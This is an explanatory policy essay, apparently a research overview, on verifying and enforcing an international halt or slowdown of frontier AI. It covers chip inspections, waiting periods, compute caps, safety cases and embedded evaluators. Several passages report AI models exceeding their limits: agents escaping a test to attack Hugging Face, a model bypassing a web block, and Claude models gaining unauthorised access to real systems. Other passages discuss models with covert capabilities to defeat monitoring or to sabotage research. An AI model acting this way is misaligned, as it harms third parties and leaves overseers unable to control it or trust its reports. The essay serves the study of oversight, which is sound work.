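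Armed forces are likely to be the hardest group to persuade to accept inspections. A government might allow an inspector into a commercial data centre but not into a site where the army plans operations, even if the chips are identical. Harack and colleagues recommend keeping AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites when possible, so that inspectors checking chips don't also see missiles. This won't help if the AI's work is itself secret. Exempting military computing would solve the secrecy problem, but it would also create an obvious place to train a forbidden model.

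### From evidence to a verdict

People still have to decide what the evidence from these methods means. A shortage of 200 chips might be an accounting error or the start of a secret project. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of Plan A, objects that the plan explains in detail how to make computing visible but has no real procedures for deciding what to do next. Officials may accept a weak excuse because they don't want a crisis, or treat any discrepancy as cheating because they already distrust the other side.

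False alarms make this harder. If inspectors check 1,000 sites every month with a test that wrongly raises an alarm 1% of the time, they get about 120 false alarms a year. If a violation happens once a decade and the test catches 90% of violations, only about one alarm in 1,300 is real, and officials would soon learn to ignore the alarms.

Adding different tests makes it much more likely that an alarm is real. If a second, independent test has the same error rates as the first, about 6% of the alarms that both tests raise are real. With a third such test, the figure rises to about 86%. This is why Harack and colleagues recommend combining methods with different weaknesses, and why a gap in the sales records should lead to a check of the power data and then a visit. The improvement depends on the tests being independent, because three tests that rely on the same company's records might all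 be wrong together.

Supporters of verification can also reply that arms control has never removed human judgement. Harack and colleagues point out that near the end of the Cold War, better ways to verify missiles expanded what negotiators could agree to and helped make the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles possible. The MIRI agreement would let American and Chinese agencies collect and assess their own evidence, so neither country would have to accept the other's interpretation. Negotiators could decide in advance how large a discrepancy triggers an inspection, which would give officials less room to explain discrepancies away.

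How much time officials have for these procedures depends on the plan. In the Forethought essay on Plan A's stockpile of computing power, Tom Davidson warns that detection within several days could be too slow, because a runaway burst of AI progress might already be over. Under an early halt, when the best models can't yet improve themselves without help, officials could probably spend a week checking whether an alarm was real. Late in Plan A, they might have to respond within hours, before a second or third test could rule out a mistake.

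## Stopping projects that are already under way

Inspectors can confirm that a company has stopped only if governments have told it exactly what to stop. On the day a halt begins, a frontier developer might have a large training run half finished, dozens of smaller experiments in progress, several models serving customers and another that it hasn't released. The MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues covers some of this in detail and leaves other parts open. Under Plan A, training resumes after the opening pause, but companies would still go through many of the same steps.

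### Declaring the chips

Under the MIRI draft, each country must gather every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents into declared facilities within 120 days of the agreement taking effect. By the same deadline, it must submit a register of the chips' locations, types, serial numbers and connections, and then update it at least every 90 days. Moving chips requires 14 days' notice and the technical body's approval. A broken chip counts as working until inspectors certify its destruction, so nobody can write chips off as scrap and repair them later.

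An appendix gives a different timetable, which starts with the largest clusters. The last two columns show how long a cluster of each size would take to reach the limit for training a new model (10²⁴ FLOP) and the limit for further training of an existing one (10²³ FLOP).

| Deadline | Clusters under monitoring | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 10²³ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | Above 10,000 H100-equivalents | 1.2 days | 3 hours |
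| Day 10 | Above 1,000 | 12 days | 1.2 days |
| Day 100 | Above 100 | 117 days | 12 days |
| Year 2 | Above 16 | 2 years | 10 weeks |

The deadlines closely match the third column, so inspectors would reach each cluster at about the time it could finish training an illegal model from scratch. They would be too late to enforce the lower limit, which a cluster of 100 chips could exceed almost three months before monitoring was required. The two-year deadline also conflicts with the 120 days in the draft, and negotiators would have to choose between them.

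Monitoring the largest sites on the first day requires a lot of preparation. Scher and colleagues expect governments to have located every cluster above 1,000 H100-equivalents and trained the inspectors before the agreement starts. Plan A also begins with declarations of computing power.

### Stopping a run halfway

Developers regularly save copies of a model, called checkpoints, during training so that a crash doesn't destroy months of work. A company that switches off a run can therefore restart it later from the last checkpoint. Under the MIRI draft, a government that discovers a run above the limit must report and halt it, and the run may resume only with the technical body's approval. The draft doesn't say whether the company may keep the checkpoints.

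The definitions partly fill this gap. Any training of a model that predates the agreement counts as further training, which the draft caps at 10²³ FLOP. A developer who had to stop halfway through a run of 10²⁶ FLOP could therefore add only 0.1% of the planned total. But the definitions leave unclear whether a half-trained model counts as an existing model that its owner may use, and whether several small runs on the same model count together toward the cap. If each run counts separately, a developer could legally exceed the cap by splitting the training into small runs.

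The start date may matter more than either question. None of the draft's fifteen articles specifies when the agreement takes effect, and the START nuclear weapons treaty took effect three years after the two sides signed it. Companies would have a strong incentive to finish their runs during such a gap. A site with 100,000 H100s can complete 10²⁶ FLOP in about 12 days, so even four months would be enough for ten such runs. Governments could prevent this rush by freezing large runs while they negotiate, as they do in Plan A's opening pause.

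### Guarding the weights and choosing which models may run

The MIRI draft has no article on protecting the weights of closed models. The technical body must keep its own systems secure, and an appendix advises governments to improve security at AI projects so that terrorists and rogue states can't get hold of them. Security becomes more urgent during a halt because nobody may train a better model, so a stolen one that would fall behind within months today stays at the frontier until the halt ends. Under Plan A, the weights remain secret even though companies publish their methods.

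A company that serves customers around the world keeps copies of its models in many data centres. Over an ordinary one-gigabit connection, someone could copy a model with a trillion one-byte weights in a little over two hours. It would make sense to secure the weights before stopping the runs, by counting the copies, moving unreleased models and checkpoints to a few guarded sites, and giving fewer people access. Employees who expect to lose their jobs may be more tempted to take a copy.

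The draft lets people keep using existing AI, including the current versions of ChatGPT. But the technical body would test only models that developers train, or train further, under the agreement's limits. A company could therefore finish a far more capable model the day before the halt and start selling it untested the day after. A stricter agreement could allow only models that were already public on an earlier date and require developers to withhold the rest until they pass a test. This rule would also give companies less reason to rush to finish models before the halt, but it would not work for open-weight models.

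### Why it is easier to stop early

Scher and colleagues want to halt training before anyone builds a dangerous model, partly because nobody can reliably predict when a dangerous capability will appear. If developers stop only after a dangerous model exists, inspectors have to control how people run it as well as how they train new ones.

Running a model is much harder to police than training one. Training with 10²⁶ FLOP takes thousands of chips for months, but the finished model can run on a cluster small enough to escape monitoring. Nobody can prove that every copy has been deleted, because even after one machine's memory is perfectly wiped, other machines may still hold copies. Inspectors may also have to read an agent's work to tell whether its use is legal, since an agent writing software for a bank sends out much the same traffic as one writing code for a forbidden experiment.

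In 2025 Scher and colleagues thought it wasn't obvious that existing models could contribute much to building superintelligence. That view is doubtful now that AI does a growing share of the research. Companies already check whether users are trying to make biological weapons, but Scher and colleagues don't know how thorough those checks are, and they worry that monitoring will become less reliable as models improve. Further delay would also let chips spread to more places and give governments time to build large secret sites, which they think probably don't exist yet.

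### Converting data centres and reassigning staff

Under the MIRI draft, large data centres could keep their locations and owners. Inspectors would install cameras and could restrict the chips' speed, numerical precision and connections, so the site could serve customers but not train large models. If inspectors couldn't tell what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off. Clusters below 1,000 H100-equivalents would move to larger facilities, and their owners would use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. Governments could encourage owners to cooperate by buying their chips or subsidising their electricity.

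Some American industries already operate under permanent inspection. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations two inspectors at each commercial nuclear plant, and slaughterhouses can't operate without government inspectors present. The draft doesn't settle who would pay for the conversion, or what would happen if customers didn't need all the chips that companies had used for training. These questions matter less under Plan A, where companies would expect to train again and would want to keep their fast networks intact.

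The draft covers monitoring researchers in more detail than employing them. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, track where they work, and place auditors inside former AI companies. Each country would also have to provide a secure way to report accidental discoveries. Scher and colleagues point out that after the Second World War the United States gave German rocket engineers jobs, partly to control how they used their knowledge.

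Paying researchers generously would be affordable. The drafters estimated in 2025 that the top AI companies had about 5,000 technical staff, and the head of an Amazon AI lab estimated that fewer than 150 people were worth trusting with a frontier budget. Paying 5,000 people $1 million each per year would cost $5 billion a year. At 2025 prices, the world's stock of AI chips would cost more than a hundred times that. The industry has grown since, but paying researchers would still be one of the cheaper parts of a halt.

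### Reaching a halt in stages

Scher and colleagues don't expect governments to adopt all this at once. They outline six stages, which they call a hypothetical scenario rather than a recommendation. The only trigger they name for moving from one stage to the next is growing political will, so the triggers in the last column below are only one possible set.

| Stage | Main steps | A possible trigger |
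|---|---|---|
| 1. First transparency | The US and China promise not to be the first to use AI cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and start tracking chips | A serious incident that worries both governments |
| 2. Regular communication | Secure channels, yearly confidential disclosures about powerful systems, and notice of major training runs | Early chip declarations that roughly match each side's intelligence |
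| 3. Limits and trials | Negotiations on the full set of limits, and tests of verification | AI speeding up research by more than an agreed amount |
| 4. The halt | The full agreement takes effect | Verification trials that withstand expert attack |
| 5. Preparing for superintelligence | Work on alignment, misuse, unemployment and concentrated power | The start of the halt |
| 6. Building it safely | Governments put the solutions into practice | Agreement that those solutions work |

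A gradual start lets two distrustful governments test each other with little at stake, and arms control has often developed this way. However, companies face no limits during the first two stages. The START treaty took nine years of intermittent negotiation, while the AI Futures Project expects a superhuman AI researcher to arrive in 2027. If that forecast is even roughly right, governments would have to run several stages at once. They would also need triggers that come well before the danger. The trigger suggested for stage 3 may already have occurred at Anthropic, depending on the amount the parties chose.

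Governments can make some preparations without committing to a halt. Scher and colleagues recommend mapping the world's AI chips, funding trials of verification equipment, setting up hotlines and training specialists. They also urge governments not to build covert data centres. Most of this would be equally useful for a slowdown. The AI safety channel that Trump and Xi agreed to set up could become part of the second stage.

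### Rivals and investors

Developers fear that a rival will overtake them if they stop, and a worldwide halt removes much of that fear. But it also locks in companies' relative positions on the day it starts. The company with the best finished model would keep the best legal product for years, while a competitor two weeks from finishing a better one would lose its investment. Companies that accept the idea of a halt could therefore still fight over when it starts.

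Investors stand to lose more. Basu reports that Anthropic, in its leaked prospectus, laid out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and warned that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. To be worth that much at 20 times its annual profit, a company would need to earn $70 billion a year. At these prices, investors are mostly paying for models that nobody has trained yet. A halt would leave companies the income from existing models but ban the new ones that this expected growth depends on. Plan A would only postpone the growth, so investors would probably resist that plan less.

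### What US law allows

Competitors that agree among themselves to stop training could break competition law. The US Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts usually condemn a deal between competitors to limit output without weighing its benefits. A safety motive may not protect such a deal. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe work. Shared safety standards are easier to defend than a joint promise not to build a product.

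Government involvement would solve most of this antitrust problem. Companies can legally lobby together for a limit and obey one that Congress imposes. Congress could also exempt them from antitrust law. The Defense Production Act has long offered companies a defence against antitrust claims over voluntary agreements that the president sponsors for national defence. But its main purpose is to increase the supply of scarce goods, so it would be poorly suited to an agreement to produce less.

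A US president would probably need a new law to order a halt. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills without authority from Congress. International agreements often need domestic legislation too. Scher and colleagues note that Congress passed a law in 1998 to carry out the Chemical Weapons Convention, and amended the Clean Air Act after the United States ratified the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting substances.

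Existing US powers mostly restrict the sharing of technology and information. Export controls require a company to get a licence before giving controlled technology to a foreign national, even inside the United States. This could disrupt AI companies with many foreign employees, but their American staff could continue training models. Another law lets agencies impose secrecy on patent applications, but a company can avoid this by not filing. A broader ban on publishing research would face a challenge under the First Amendment, which protects free speech.

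Property rights would make some measures expensive. Scher and colleagues suggest that the government could take chips under the Fifth Amendment if it paid fair compensation. Leaving data centres in private hands would avoid most of that cost, but owners could still sue if a rule destroyed nearly all the value of their property. Companies might bring a similar claim against Plan A, which would require them to publish their trade secrets, because the Supreme Court held in 1984 that trade secrets can count as property.

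Congress has not enacted the ban on superintelligence that Sanders and Casar proposed. The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) was also still a proposal in July 2026.

### What the companies' employees asked for

In July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter that 1,171 of them eventually signed. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They argued that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the means for all of them to slow down together.

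*1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) points out that the employees did not ask anyone to pause or slow down yet. They also proposed no limit on training and no deadline for having the tools ready. Both people who want a halt next year and people who hope never to use the tools could therefore sign the letter.

The signatories' positions are more informative. They include Amodei and several of Anthropic's other co-founders, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Anca Dragan, who leads AI safety at Google. Anthropic and OpenAI officially endorsed the letter. If the companies still had the estimated 5,000 technical staff and every signatory were one of them, almost a quarter of those staff would have signed. The real share is probably lower, since the companies have grown.

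These people risked little by signing, especially once their bosses had signed, so the letter is weak evidence that they would accept a halt that wiped out the value of their shares. It is better evidence about whether developers believe that others want restraint. John Schulman, chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need to coordinate. In a race where each developer would stop if it expected the others to stop, that knowledge makes stopping more likely. Schulman also wanted companies to start designing mechanisms for coordinating before the government got involved. Anthropic has since delayed one training run by six weeks, but no company has stopped its research.

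### What the companies signed

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026 commits companies to specific safety practices, but not to slowing down. Sundar Pichai signed it for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI, and the accord uses it in that sense (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*).

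Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and guard against unintended hacking.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
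4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements and leaves each company in charge of its own conduct. *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) quotes the signatories' belief that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". None of the layers caps a training run or requires a company to stop one.

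Deutscher notes that several of the practices were already in place and had not prevented serious failures. The OpenAI model behind the attack on Hugging Face had bypassed a mechanism meant to keep it off the web. According to a *New York Times* report that Basu cites, OpenAI's leaders had also dismissed internal safety warnings months before its models started to hack other organisations' systems. An independent board committee might have taken those warnings more seriously, so the fourth layer could be an improvement if its members are willing to overrule management.

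Under the accord, the companies now have until 31 December to hire outside auditors, and they have set dates in January for control standards and board reviews (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). Auditors who already know a company's systems could help confirm that it had stopped a training run. Foreign governments would still want their own inspectors, because the company chooses and pays these auditors.

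## Changing the projects that are allowed to continue

Under a slowdown, companies keep training new models, so an agreement has to change how those companies work. *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht, 2026) says nobody knows what "pacing" would mean in practice, and expects policymakers to adopt a flawed version if nobody prepares a better one. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 made the question urgent, because it showed that AI agents could escape a test and act together against a real company. Most detailed proposals since then try to slow the use of AI to build better AI.

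### Waiting before a new model does research

Today, a company can use a newly trained model to help develop the next one immediately. Amodei wants a law that would make the company wait, initially for 60 to 90 days, whenever a new model is significantly more capable than earlier ones. An agency could extend the wait substantially. The restriction would cover only work that makes future models more capable, so the company could still test the new model and use it for safety research.

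The AI Futures Project had suggested a longer wait in August 2026. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) would let companies use a model for AI research only if it finished training at least nine months earlier. They think this would slow the pace and also postpone the day when a misaligned model could sabotage research or train its successor to share its goals.

An auditor would need to know when the wait began. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes that the developer send the auditor a hash, a short digital fingerprint, of the model's exact weights. For a fixed number of days afterwards, starting at 10 and possibly rising to 90, the developer could use that version only for safety testing. It could keep training the model, because a ban on further training would encourage developers to submit fewer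 versions for testing. In an emergency, the auditor could release one named model early, for example to counter another model that was already causing damage.

A company could try to avoid the rule by improving its models in steps too small to count as significant. To prevent this, annawang would compare each model with the last one that completed its wait, so the small steps would add up. But a hash proves only that a certain model existed on a certain date. It can't show whether the company is using a model it never filed, so the auditor would also need records of what runs on the company's machines.

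### How much time a wait gains

The AI Futures Project has used its model of how AI speeds up AI research to estimate the effect of waiting periods. Gould and Bostock separately ran the project's model in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (2026) to estimate how long waiting periods would delay superintelligence.

| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
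|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60–90 days | About 2 months | 3.5–5 months | 126 days (for a 60-day wait) |

The first two columns of delays are medians of very wide distributions, and Lifland stresses how uncertain they are. The 60–90 day estimates assume the rule starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in a model, which Lifland calls generous. The 14-day estimates assume the company follows the rule throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research. Gould and Bostock's figures are consistent with Lifland's but come from the same model, so they don't confirm that it is right.

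The delays are short because, as Gould and Bostock point out, research continues during the wait with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind. Suppose AI progress doubles the speed of research every four months. A company whose AI researchers are always two months out of date then works at about 71% of full speed (2^(−2/4) ≈ 0.71). If the speed doubles every month, the same lag leaves the company at 25%. A wait therefore slows research only a little at first and more as progress accelerates, which helps explain why the delays in the table grow from left to right.

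Critics think the proposal is far too weak. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, assumes that six more generations of models separate today's AI from the point of no return, and that nothing useful happens during any of the waits. Under those assumptions, a 14-day wait would gain 84 days. Gould and Bostock's estimate is less than half of that. Häggström thinks Anthropic should stop altogether, but even someone who accepts Amodei's aim of "an extra year or two" has reason to object. Gould and Bostock estimate that each day of a 60-day wait delays superintelligence by about 2.1 days. If that ratio held for longer waits, a one-year delay would need a wait of almost six months.

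### Anthropic's own measures

Anthropic adopted the 14-day version in November 2026. After training any model that advances the frontier, it will wait two weeks before using that model for research on making future models more capable. Amodei called this an experiment and "a first small step".

Anthropic delayed pretraining by at least six weeks, from November to January. In the passage that StanislavKrym quotes, Amodei writes that the company wanted a higher standard of security and alignment than it had. No incident or credible suspicion of one had prompted the decision. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Anthropic would postpone the run further if necessary. In Lifland's model, the delay gains two or three days, but that gain was not its purpose, and the model doesn't measure the benefit of preventing a theft. If the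 delay does prevent one, it will have been worth much more than the model's estimate.

One commenter under StanislavKrym's post wondered whether the delay was real, since Anthropic might have finished pretraining other models and already planned to spend these weeks on later stages of training. Another comment points out that the company is also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety, which would be a lot to give up for a pretense. Outsiders can't tell from a public announcement whether the delay is real, but access to the company's training schedule would probably settle it.

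### Capping the computing spent on research

A government could also let companies use any model they like but limit the computing power they devote to research. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) describes how this might work. A company would log every job on its chips, including who ran it, on what hardware and for how long. AI classifiers and human staff would then sort the jobs into those that make AI more capable and those that don't. The company would publish the totals, and an independent auditor would check them.

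In Larsen and Dean's example, a company spends 64% of its computing on capabilities research, 19% on serving customers and 4% on research that doesn't improve capabilities. A cap would force it to move most of that 64% to the other two uses. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay the "intelligence explosion", or runaway recursive self-improvement, by a year. That is much longer than any of the waits in the table, but they still think it most likely isn't enough to prevent an AI takeover. They would use the year to set up something more durable, such as Plan A or the MIRI agreement. They published the proposal quickly and aren't very confident in any of its details.

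The cap could weaken as companies grow. If it limits capabilities research to 15% of a company's computing, and the company doubles its total computing every year, then after just over two years that 15% would exceed the 64% of the original total that the company used for capabilities research before the cap. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, suggests limiting research to 10% of what companies spent on computing at the end of 2026. That limit would not rise as companies built more data centres. Better methods would still let companies do more research within it, just as they get more out of a limited amount of training.

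Auditors would also have to decide what counts as capabilities research. Larsen and Dean admit that they can't define it precisely, and would include any work that makes AI more capable even if it also makes AI safer. This closes a loophole but puts a lot of alignment research under the cap, where it has to compete with research on new products.

Lifland and colleagues propose a rule that avoids some of these problems. Companies would have to use at least 70% of their computing to serve customers and at least 25% for safety research, leaving at most 5% for everything else. They would also have to publish the code and results of their safety research, with limited exceptions. Auditors wouldn't need to judge whether each safety project secretly improved capabilities, because a company would be giving any valuable discovery from that research to its competitors.

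How much a cap slows progress depends on how much computing research needs. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models the length of tasks AI can complete. In that model, halving the growth rate of computing also halves the growth rate of task length, so a length that had doubled every six months would take a year to double. The model assumes that better methods come from experiments, which need computing. If thousands of AI agents could find better methods mostly by thinking, a cap would slow progress less. The AI Futures Project's models also treat experiments as the main bottleneck, so the one-year estimate has the same weakness.

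Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, questions whether capabilities research is the right place to make cuts. In Gan's economic model, a company divides its computing among capabilities research, safety research and customers, and a regulator tries to reduce the risk of catastrophe. Moving computing from customers to safety research early lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if AI is less dangerous to begin with. The best rule Gan tested that also cuts capabilities research lowered the chance by at most one more percentage point. Taking computing from customers is almost the opposite of Larsen and Dean's advice, which would give them more. But Gan's regulator has to meet a deadline for every new capability and limit what customers lose, and these conditions rule out a long slowdown. The model is therefore more useful for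 deciding how to use a short delay than for choosing between a short delay and a long one.

### Permission tied to a safety case

Amodei prefers to judge the models themselves. He would block the training or use of models that reach certain capability levels unless safety and security had improved to match. The government would have the power to stop both commercial releases and use inside a company. To get permission, a developer would have to present a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the model is safe enough for its intended use. If the government or its auditors were not convinced, the developer would have to stop until it fixed the problem.

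Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) gives an example of such an argument. Its section on misalignment makes eight main claims. The first is that the company's models are unlikely to have "strong covert capabilities", meaning that they probably can't deliberately defeat the methods Anthropic uses to watch them. Several later claims depend on this one. A long search that finds little bad behaviour is good evidence that little exists if the model can't hide it, but almost no evidence if it can. Anthropic lists the possibility that its models can hide bad behaviour among the report's limitations.

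In principle, safety cases have a big advantage over caps because they reward companies for being careful. A company that chose a safer but less efficient design could get permission sooner, whereas a cap would slow it as much as it slows a reckless competitor. For this reason, Lifland and colleagues call a limit on risk their best guess at the ideal system. Their example is a rule requiring companies to create less than 1% existential risk per month. A 1% risk every month would compound to about 11% over a year (1 − 0.99¹² ≈ 0.11), so even this rule might be too lax. A bigger problem is that nobody can tell a monthly risk of 1% from one of 0.1% or 5%.

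Westover, also of the AI Futures Project, argues against relying on safety cases now because nobody knows, even in theory, what a convincing case would look like for a model capable enough to be dangerous. Auditors would have to rely on their own judgement while under heavy pressure to let development continue, and Westover expects companies would carry on much as before "with a stamp of approval". Different auditors might also treat similar companies differently.

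Some of Westover's objections would apply even if auditors could perfectly predict the harm from using a model. A company close to building a dangerous model has already developed most of the recipe, which a thief could take before the model exists. Rivals would also find it hard to believe a company's promise to stop once things get dangerous, but accepting a burdensome limit today shows that the company is serious. And if a bad test result can block a model, companies have a reason to run fewer tests. Westover compares the approach to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge, even though the brakes might be weaker than the driver thinks.

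Amodei could reply that a computing cap needs judgement too, since someone has to classify millions of jobs. That is true, but if auditors misclassify some jobs, a company might spend 18% of its computing on capabilities research instead of 15%, whereas if they wrongly accept a safety case, a dangerous model goes into use. On the other hand, a cap applies equally to dangerous and safe models, so it delays both and eventually permits both.

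The two sides agree on more than this dispute suggests. Amodei also wants waiting periods, which don't depend on a safety case. Lifland supports mandatory risk assessments and thinks governments should be able to block a model, though he considers contested judgement calls unavoidable. Westover would impose simple limits first, develop a science of risk assessment while they are in force, and later base decisions on that science. This order seems sensible if the science is as immature as he says. Recent attempts at outside review offer some evidence on whether it is.

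### What outside reviewers can establish today

In October 2026, the evaluator METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which examined Anthropic's claim that in July its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm. The reviewers' best guess was that the claim was correct, but mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

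The reviewers could reach a conclusion, but it depended on something that becomes less true with each new model. A safety case has to work when models can cause a catastrophe, and the review gives little reason to think Anthropic could have made one that would.

The review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could veto publication, although it asked only for minor changes and removed nothing. METR had much better access for a second review, which covered the risks from AI automating AI research. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers again agreed that catastrophic risk was low in July, but thought that the models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Even with better access, the review did not settle whether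 the models had crossed a threshold that the company itself had set. Under a system of permissions, a disagreement like this could decide whether a company has to stop.

Outside review has been more successful at getting facts into the open. In July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how, in August, staff assembling transcripts to share with METR discovered a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident from January. Anthropic then broadened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. Anthropic found the fourth incident itself, but it looked more carefully because METR was going to read the transcripts.

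### Terms for embedded evaluators

Embedded evaluators, who have nearly the same access as employees, could check a computing cap against the company's own records or see whether staff leave a new model alone for 14 days. Amodei wants the law to require this access at every frontier company, but for now each company sets its own terms. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started work at the company. OpenAI described its arrangements a month later in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026).

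| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Six METR staff, plus other organisations with less access | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
| What they can see | Roughly what an employee can | What falls within each evaluator's agreed scope |
| Who decides to publish | METR, with no company veto; the others have narrower rights | The evaluators |
| What the company can hold back | Narrow redactions | Confidential information; it can also ask for delays |

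Anthropic's terms seem better for a broad investigation, because METR can follow a problem that nobody expected. OpenAI has brought in more organisations, whose separate findings could reveal a mistake that one team would miss, but a problem may lie outside all of their agreed scopes. The rights to redact may matter more than these differences. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, emphasises that Anthropic can't block METR's reports. But Anthropic redacted parts of METR's November assessment of AI research at the company, so readers had to take METR's word for much of the conclusion. Anthropic said it made the redactions to avoid helping other developers, and METR was free to say which findings depended on the missing material.

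*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, has only as much authority as Anthropic chooses to give it, and isn't independent enough. METR acknowledges that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that hosts some of those people. The rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify some of METR's staff. Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners who work inside banks, but bank examiners have legal powers and a bank can't ask them to leave.

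A law could fix the lack of authority, and public money could pay for more evaluators. Independence is harder to get, because few people understand frontier models well and most of them have worked at the companies or know someone who does. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said access is of limited use without expertise and tests that others can repeat.

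### Publishing the research

Plan A goes further and would open companies' research to everyone, which would give companies less reason to chase breakthroughs. At first, though, it might speed up the leader's competitors by giving them the leader's methods. Disclosure therefore needs to come with limits on how people may use those methods.

Companies would also lose some of their incentive to do safety research, because competitors could use the results for free. Plan A would solve this with large public subsidies for alignment research. It also considers patents that would let the inventor of a safety technique use more capable models for a while.

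Governments could choose less openness. One of the authors has estimated what three versions would give away and what outsiders would learn.

| Version | Who sees the code and methods | Share of all progress that a secret project could use | Share of safety-relevant information that reaches the wider world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | Everyone, though weights stay secret | 38% | 90% |
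| Filtered transparency | Isolated auditors and researchers, who send out redacted reports | 24% | 40% |
| Algorithmic security | Isolated auditors and researchers, who occasionally send out a single yes or no | 7% | 0% |

These numbers are guesses, but they suggest that the middle option isn't an obvious compromise. Compared with full openness, it cuts the leak to secret projects by about a third but cuts the information available to outsiders by more than half. METR's reviews of Anthropic resemble the middle option, and readers of the redacted assessment have already been in the outsiders' position.

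### From one country to many

A country can start using most of these tools by itself. Lifland and colleagues think the US government could require companies to slow down with almost no further preparation, beginning with a temporary pause during which companies use all their computing power to serve customers. They argue that this would also slow China, since Chinese companies rely partly on American models and methods. They want to turn domestic rules into international ones as early as possible. Each tool would raise new problems when applied internationally.

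| Tool | What a foreign government would have to check | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting period | When each model was finished, and that no undeclared model does research | Companies file some models and hide others |
| Computing cap | How many chips there are and what each job was for | The two sides classify the same work differently |
| Safety case | The evidence about each model | Governments disagree about how much risk is acceptable |
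| Embedded evaluators | That evaluators see what matters and can report it | The host country treats foreign evaluators as spies |
| Research disclosure | That companies run the code they publish | Companies keep their best discoveries back |

Waiting periods may be the easiest measure to extend between countries. Two countries could exchange hashes of model weights without revealing anything about the models, and the network taps that engineers are testing could help show which weights a data centre was running. Safety cases would be much harder to extend. METR and Anthropic disagreed about a threshold even though they work closely together, and American and Chinese officials would have far less reason to trust each other's judgement.

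Evaluators have at least shown that they can work across several companies. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment of the risk that AI agents used inside the companies might go rogue. All four are American, and nobody has yet tried this with a Chinese developer.

Under a cap, the parties would also have to decide what counts as equal treatment. By the figures Davidson uses, the United States has about 80% of the world's AI computing and China about 8%. If both limited research to 15% of their computing, American companies could use ten times as much computing for research as Chinese companies. China would have good reason to ask for the same absolute limit on both sides. To match what China could use under a 15% cap, the United States would have to limit research to 1.5% of its computing.

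## Who would govern the agreement and decide when it ends

An agreement needs a body that makes decisions, inspectors who report to it, a quick way to revise the limits and a procedure for disputes. The United States might, for example, want both countries to devote the same percentage of their computing to research, while China wants both to use the same absolute amount. The hardest part to design is what happens when members disagree, because doing nothing usually suits one of them.

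### Two governments with a veto each

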